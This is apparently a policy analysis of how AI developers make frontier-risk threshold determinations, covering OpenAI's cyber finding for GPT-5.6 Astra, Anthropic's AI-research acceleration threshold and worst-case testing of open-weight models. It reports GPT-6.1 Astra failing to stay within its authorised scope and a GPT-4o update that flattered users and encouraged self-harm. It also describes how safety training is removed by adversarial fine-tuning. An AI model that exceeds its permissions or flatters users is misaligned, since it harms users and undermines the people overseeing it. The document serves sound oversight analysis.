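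Most of that restriction did not come from the Critical finding. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, completed only 5% of the same tasks. Astra's release added monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model itself, which can interrupt people who aren't doing security work. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, especially long ones. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their systems.

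### The separate decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical, then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed an account that the newer model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said only that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

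A capability finding describes what a model can do, while the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what it did without permission. A model that ignores its limits is more dangerous if it can also break into well-defended systems. But a model rated Critical can still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough, and a less capable model can fail an alignment test.

### How Anthropic handled its Mythos models

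None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework covers helping people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic can therefore release a model with strong hacking abilities without making a formal finding about them.

Anthropic still restricted those abilities in June, by adding cyber filters to Claude Fable 5 and offering Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Axios quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as calling the approach "deliberately more conservative". For customers, the result was similar to OpenAI's later split between standard access and Daybreak Blue.

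The frameworks differ more in what they require before release. OpenAI must protect a model that reaches its Critical threshold while the model is still in development. Anthropic's closest equivalent is a threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems, which mainly commits the company to publishing descriptions.

Anthropic's approach lets it add filters without first deciding whether a model can attack "many" systems or how "hardened" they are. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders a specific claim to test and a promise to hold the company to. The difference also affects OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a Critical model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic will not announce that a Mythos model has reached OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI would have to establish that itself.

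## Deciding whether AI is doubling the pace of AI development

OpenAI could settle its cybersecurity question by having a model attack real software. Anthropic has no comparable test for its automated-research threshold, because that threshold mainly concerns how fast successive models improve, which can't be measured by testing one model. Anthropic has to compare its recent models with older ones, decide whether improvement has sped up, and judge how much of the speed-up AI caused.

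Earlier versions of the policy used something closer to an ordinary skill test. In March 2025, Anthropic split its research threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. Anthropic applied the entry-level test to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The rewritten policy, which contains the current threshold, took effect two weeks later.

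### Two ways to meet the threshold

A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Zinner reports that Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, the model it released in November, was close to meeting it. Full replacement may not be far off, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

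Anthropic can also meet the threshold through the pace of progress, without any model replacing its staff. As Zinner describes the policy, this takes three things:

- Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at a baseline pace.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
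- If the trend continues, it will probably bring even greater acceleration.

"Progress" here means the overall capability of the models. Some readers of version 3.0 thought it might mean the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic ruled that reading out in April 2026. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress, because they may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

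The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. Because the wording includes "expect," the company can declare the threshold met before its measurements show a doubling, and before it has trained the models that would produce one.

### What a doubling looks like

Suppose an index of model capability stands at 100 and normally rises by 10 points a year. It would reach 120 after two years at that pace, or after one year if the pace doubled.

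A company that waits to observe a doubling will find out late. With the same numbers, if the pace doubles on 1 January, the index reaches 105 at the end of March instead of 102.5. Individual models might easily score three points above or below the trend, so nobody could yet tell a doubling from ordinary variation. By the end of December the gap is a clear 10 points, but the company has by then done a year of faster research under its old precautions. The scores also lag behind the research, because a model has to be trained before anyone can test it.

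Zinner points out that Anthropic has run into this problem itself. In its original prospectus of 26 October, the company warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before.

### The negative findings of February and August

When Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, it admitted that such findings were becoming more subjective. The company's first Risk Report, also from February, drew on a survey of how its staff used the models, its own research tests, and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR classed all three as non-public evidence.

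In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get answers from such surveys that matched what people's work later showed. METR also criticized Anthropic for neglecting the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

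Others had doubted such surveys too. Participants in a LessWrong thread started by wunan discussed an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of a model estimated their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high figures. One participant did not believe the numbers, citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The thread also quotes the opposite worry, that Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

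Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best tests of research tasks.

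Anthropic's reasoning in August depended on both the size of the speed-up and its cause. Zinner reports that the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and was fairly confident that causes other than AI had started it in 2025. But the company also believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published two reports on 5 November. One reviewed the automated-research section of the August Risk Report, using the unredacted text. The other was a much broader study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October.

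For the broader study, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz adds that METR held about 15 interviews and that Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

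The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models made a large difference to this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times from less recent data in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz thinks the newer internal models rule out the explanation that there was a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change in pace, though he concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for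 it.

METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On the example scale, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace | Index after one year, starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | 117 |
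| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 119 (115 to 128) |
| METR, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 | 119.7 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | About 120 (113 to 130) |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 120 |

METR calculated the figure of 1.97 in its review of the August report. This fits Anthropic's wording, "less than a factor of 2", but readers of the public version could not have known that the company's own numbers came so close to 2. METR thought the public text understated the acceleration. METR considered a crossing by 15 July plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not happened.

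### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration under way in October, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considered that share. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it had lasted.

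Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress.

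Both figures could be right. For example, if a 100-day project is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about 4 days instead of 50. The waiting still takes 50 days, so the project finishes in about 54 days, only 1.85 times as fast as before. AI that designed better experiments could speed up the project further by shortening the wait.

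Counts of output have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer and said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. METR argued in a separate note that the gain per researcher was plausibly more than twofold. But even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't show whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the policy defines the threshold by the progress of the models.

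The 80% estimate leads to a harder question about the policy itself. With the index rising by 19 points a year where it used to rise by 10, the acceleration is 9 points. If AI supplies 80% of that, it adds 7.2 points, and other improvements add 1.8. Without AI, then, the index would now be rising by 11.8 points a year. The actual pace is 1.9 times the historical rate but only about 1.6 times the rate Anthropic could expect today without AI:

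$$\frac{19}{10} = 1.9, \qquad \frac{19}{10 + 0.2 \times 9} = \frac{19}{11.8} \approx 1.6.$$

Anthropic's policy calls for comparing progress with both what the company would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them. The October evidence falls well short of a doubling if "expect" refers to the research Anthropic could do today without AI, but it comes close to one if the historical rate is a fair guide to that expectation. The policy requires AI to account for only "a substantial part" of the doubling, which favours the historical reading because it leaves room for other causes.

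### The choice of baseline

Any estimate of acceleration also depends on which years count as normal. METR measured from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace on the example scale were 13 points a year, a year with 19 points of progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast as usual. Version 3.0 of the policy compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. A developer that can choose its baseline later can move the result to either side of the threshold.

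The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at work that requires taste or long-term planning. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high. The estimate might also be too low if automating more research tasks keeps adding speed.

Another common measure is even less precise. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If task length doubles every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, which could hide a large acceleration or make ordinary progress look like one. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have tried using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity,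 mathematics and algorithms instead of benchmarks. These records are closer to what people care about, but they lag further behind the research.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic's formal position changed during the two weeks it spent revising its prospectus. It had earlier stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it dropped the earlier statement and wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold.

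The new determination was based on expected progress rather than on "what we have observed from current models", so it did not contradict the previous day's tentative negative finding for Mythos 5.2. But the threshold mostly concerns a trend, which a finding about one model doesn't fit well, and someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that Anthropic as a whole was still below the threshold.

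Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader who followed the company's safety publications could therefore have missed it, even though it appeared in a document where false statements can carry legal liability.

METR published its reports between the two filings, but the timing does not establish that they prompted the changes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, said on 5 November only that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that companies revise these documents for several reasons, including questions from regulators, new business developments and their own choices about disclosure. Anthropic filed another amendment on 17 November, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still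 carries the standard notice that its contents may change.

The company also had commercial reasons to emphasise acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core business plan, and as warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. Investors may therefore see a finding that AI is about to double the pace of development as a success. But the same finding invites regulation and commits the company to more safety work, so the company also has incentives not to report it.

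Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of the finding. It warns in the filing that it "may lose visibility" into processes that humans could then find hard to understand and control. Besides the central logging and security research in its roadmap, its planned response includes systematic checks of its models' alignment. Some would examine a model's internal workings, and others would try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined.

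### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

A determination based on expectations depends on the quality of the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has not published them. It has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not describe them, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

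Anthropic used that right extensively. Mowshowitz reports that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended partly on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

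McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. He also cited commercial sensitivity, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

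The roadmap argument is persuasive for details of training methods. It is weaker for forecasts, because a rival that learned what index score Anthropic expected next October would not learn how to reach it. A published forecast would also let outsiders check the determination later, whereas an error in an unpublished one might never be discovered. If Anthropic had written that it expected the example index to reach 120 within a year, anyone with access to the scores could eventually tell whether it had been right.

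### Whether Anthropic crossed the line earlier

Some people familiar with the evidence thought the November determination was overdue. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration and thought METR's findings were consistent with what AI companies had been saying for some time.

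According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise is a reason to take the result seriously, because they were not trying to confirm what they already believed. Still, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish whether the pace of progress has doubled.

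The August finding is hard to reconcile with the word "expect". If the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, Anthropic should probably have expected a doubling soon, because an increase of less than 2% would have reached the threshold and it believed that AI was already helping to sustain the faster pace. Its best defence is that it attributed the original speed-up to other causes and could reasonably have doubted that AI's contribution would keep growing. The measurements in the next three months made that doubt harder to maintain.

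An early determination would also have been a fairly small burden for Anthropic, since under the current policy it mostly triggers safety projects and reports. Anthropic could have taken the precaution of treating the threshold as met in August, as it did with biological weapons in 2025, while it continued to study the trend.

### OpenAI's measure of self-improvement

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This measures help to researchers, which Anthropic specifically excludes from its own definition. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold without speeding up overall progress, for example if a shortage of computing power held the research back.

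OpenAI's Critical threshold is closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI would apply it to an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or to a model that lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace would have to last several months. On the example scale, this fivefold pace is a rise of 50 points a year, while Anthropic's threshold requires 20. A company progressing 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated, would be almost at Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's fivefold pace.

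OpenAI's threshold is harder to reinterpret because it uses a fixed year as the baseline, and requiring the faster pace to last several months protects against false alarms. But a company that waits through several months of progress at five times the old pace will gain more capability before it makes the finding than it used to gain in a year. The test for a superhuman research agent might give an earlier warning, if OpenAI could agree on when an agent had passed it.

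OpenAI's first Critical finding concerned cybersecurity, but the company is also working towards the ability described in its self-improvement threshold. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress on an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The framework's halt on development would apply if OpenAI made a Critical finding on self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is lower, so it gives an earlier warning, but crossing it does much less to stop the work.

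## Making the call for a model whose weights will be released

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken determination by adding filters, banning users or withdrawing the model. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

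Refusals give little protection, because users can train them away. Thousands of open-weight text models without safeguards are already available. Users can also leave out any filter that comes with the model, and the developer cannot monitor how they use it. The developer therefore has to determine whether the most dangerous version a hostile user could make from the weights would cross the threshold.

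Developers also can't protect an open-weight model with safeguards that run on their own servers. Such safeguards let OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High and still sell it. The equivalent precaution for an open-weight model is to keep the weights private. A company planning an open release therefore has a stronger motive to find that the model is below the threshold, although a mistaken finding would do more lasting harm.

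### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. The unaltered model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds in any of the three areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also covers whether attackers could train the model to reach High and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

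*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning to estimate the harm an open-weight model could do. Developers of earlier open models had often estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the published version. OpenAI's staff trained the model until it almost never refused, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High threshold in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

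They compared the altered models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Area | Test | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tacit knowledge | One point above o3 in a near-final version, below o3 in the release version |
| Biology | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the median expert's 42% |
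| Biology | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%, but above the open rivals |
| Biology | Four sets of questions from SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points below o3 |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on simulated networks, unaided | 0%, like every other model tested |

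The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. On the cybersecurity tasks, the original model had never refused and had rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed those tasks for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss model did not reach the High threshold in either area. In biology, this conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with o3. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes o3 as close to the threshold, since it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The evidence that the altered model was no better than o3 is fairly good, but a model as capable as o3 would be only slightly below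 High.

### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One result was the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have learned from online text.

During the review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

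METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. So although the reviewers could help OpenAI attack its own model more effectively, they could not check whether the result fell below those thresholds.

### Staying below the threshold and adding little

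Wallace and colleagues support an absolute claim, that the altered model stays below the capability threshold, and a marginal claim, that the release adds little to what attackers can already do with other open models. OpenAI gave the marginal claim more weight than it had in earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after this one.

Showing that a model's release adds little risk doesn't show that the model is below the High threshold. High has a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model could be well over the threshold and still add almost nothing if an equally dangerous model were already available. Nor does being below the threshold show that a release adds little, since the most capable open model in the world could still be far below High.

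OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological risk because, on most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it. This claim is more cautious than it appears, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models and so probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI cited them to support its conclusion. If the study had finished before those releases, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

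The "frog-boiling" problem can also arise across companies, even if each one measures its own step honestly. Suppose the threshold is 100 on a scale of dangerous capability, and four developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the previous developer's. Fine-tuning by attackers adds six points at first, and nine once their methods improve.

| Model | As released | Gain over the previous model | After fine-tuning today | After better fine-tuning later |
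|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | – | 92 | 95 |
| B | 89 | 3 | 95 | 98 |
| C | 92 | 3 | 98 | 101 |
| D | 95 | 3 | 101 | 104 |

Each developer after the first can truthfully claim to have added only three points. But model D crosses the threshold once someone alters it, even though its published version scores 95. Testing an altered version would reveal this before release. The developer of model C would run the same test, get 98 and release the weights, but the model would cross the threshold later, when methods improved.

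Wallace and colleagues warn about such a series and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A developer that wants to use the marginal claim could also compare its model with the best open model as of a fixed date. In the example, model D is nine points above model A, a difference that is harder to dismiss as small.

### How much effort counts as the worst case

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This was a generous budget for the time. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The attacker might therefore have nearly as much money as the original training run required, and would mainly lack the expertise. OpenAI also used its own training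 methods, which are probably better than most attackers'.

In other ways, the study may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. An attacker could also make many more attempts. The researchers estimate that the altered model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but a well-funded group could make them unnoticed while searching published software for flaws.

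Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. Casper and colleagues list others, including merging it with another model, and say that researchers have no standard procedure for testing them all. Two developers could therefore both report a "worst case" after very different efforts to find it.

Better-funded users pose another problem. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider, for example, a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then published the new weights. An attacker could download the improved model without paying for the retraining, so the most capable version in circulation might come from someone with no hostile purpose.

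A released model can also become more dangerous as closed models improve. In January 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* described how attackers can strengthen an open model using apparently harmless answers from a more capable closed one. The open model's developer can't prevent this, and the developer's original test can't measure help from closed models that don't yet exist.

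For a closed model, a developer has to forecast improvements only until its next round of tests, but a finding about an open-weight model has to hold for as long as people keep copies. Developers cannot test that far ahead, so they should leave a larger margin below the threshold and publish the budget, skills and period they assumed. Outsiders could then tell when those assumptions were outdated.

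### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can try to lower the worst case by filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. Casper and colleagues consider this more promising than making a finished model refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Hostile fine-tuning has often undone defences added after training within dozens of steps, and the best have withstood only several hundred in outside tests. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that defences against fine-tuning are vulnerable even to simple attacks. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning.

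But even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker's main obstacle might be finding suitable training material, and researchers don't yet know how much of a delay that would cause.

The results also vary with the method and subject. Kyle O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, led a study that greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats by filtering its training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

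OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction in biology data, so the reduction had no clear effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by putting biology data back, but they did not test this.

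Filtering also can't stop users from giving the model the missing information. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant textbook or paper. A low score on a knowledge test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that one method of making models forget lowered their scores on hazardous questions without proving that the knowledge was gone. To count filtering as evidence that a model is below a threshold, a developer would have to test it after hostile fine-tuning, with the relevant documents available.

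### The reasons given for open releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Their survey mostly covers models from 2025. Meta and Mistral released large open-weight models in the second half of 2026, and the published reasons for those releases are less detailed than OpenAI's were for gpt-oss.

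On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta evaluated it against its own standards for open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. The model's small size makes that rating plausible, but the rating alone doesn't show how hard Meta tried to make the model dangerous during testing.

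Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, is a harder case because it is about 27 times as large. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it extra safety training for use outside Meta's controls. Meta says the model passed release criteria drawn from its safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

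Meta's earlier findings about its closed models don't transfer to this release. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's own service. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) then found that version 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

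Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its filters and try to undo its safety training. Meta therefore needs evidence that Muse Spark Open stays below "high risk" after such changes, or an argument that the release adds little risk. Meta may have that evidence, but neither Mint nor Arab 48 describes the criteria or any results after hostile fine-tuning. Extra safety training is a weak substitute for such evidence because attackers have easily undone it in other models.

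Meta keeps its strongest models closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons. Keeping those models closed limits the risk from open release, but it doesn't show whether Muse Spark Open has crossed a capability threshold.

Mistral, a French developer, offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own servers on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, cybersecurity companies and public bodies tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. This was sensible, because that version is closer than the ordinary one to what an attacker could make.

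news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on Mistral's announcement and model card, gives no findings from those tests and no determination against a capability threshold. It reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which Mistral calls the highest rate measured among open models. That figure describes the unaltered model, so it says little about the worst case. Mistral also concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

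Mistral mainly argues that open models benefit defenders, because closed models often refuse to write the demonstration exploits defenders need, and a company could lose access to a closed model in the middle of an attack. These are good reasons to value an open model, but they don't show how dangerous it is.

Mistral would also have difficulty making the marginal claim in cybersecurity, because it can't easily argue that its release adds nothing while advertising a lead over other open models. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model was better than Chinese models in some respects, "including cyber".

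Mistral said its preview model was still in training, with "no signs of saturation", according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, and expected large improvements soon. If much of that potential remained when the weights were released, other people could train the model further, and a test of the released version would understate the worst case. By contrast, OpenAI expected only targeted gains from altering gpt-oss because that model had already been trained extensively.

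Other developers measure their models' marginal contribution against the leading Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Casper and colleagues' survey doesn't establish whether Moonshot AI and Z.ai published determinations of their own. In Meta's own results, Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Spark Open on one coding test, 85 to 76.4, but lower on a test of tool use. Such scores can't support a claim about a model's marginal contribution to weapons development or cyberattacks. That would require comparing the models on dangerous tasks, preferably after fine-tuning each of them.

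Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) that restricting foreign open models would not work and that American developers should aim to make the best ones. If Chinese and American developers keep overtaking each other, each release makes the next look like a smaller step.

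## Who signs the determination and who checks it

The person who makes the final decision about a model works for the company that built it, whether the model's weights are open or closed. At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision. OpenAI's framework lets the leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

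### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms that the leadership can renew, so a member who frequently objects may not be reappointed.

OpenAI's leadership could overrule the group by rejecting its finding that a model is High, or by accepting the finding and releasing the model against the group's advice. The framework gives leadership authority over "all final decisions" and doesn't distinguish between the two cases. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, so directors could later trace either kind of overruling, but outsiders would depend on OpenAI to disclose it.

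The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the framework, the board can also reverse a decision or order a different course. But the committee does not have to approve each determination, so a release goes ahead unless the directors step in. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which determinations either body sees.

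Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight. It argues that OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general cover decisions such as how soon to resume training after an incident. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the oversight is sufficient, because they can't see whether a committee asks hard questions in private.

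Who prepares the evidence is also disputed. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff each handle one area of risk. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Specialists may judge their own areas better, but someone still has to notice when a gain in one area weakens the safeguards in another.

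### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

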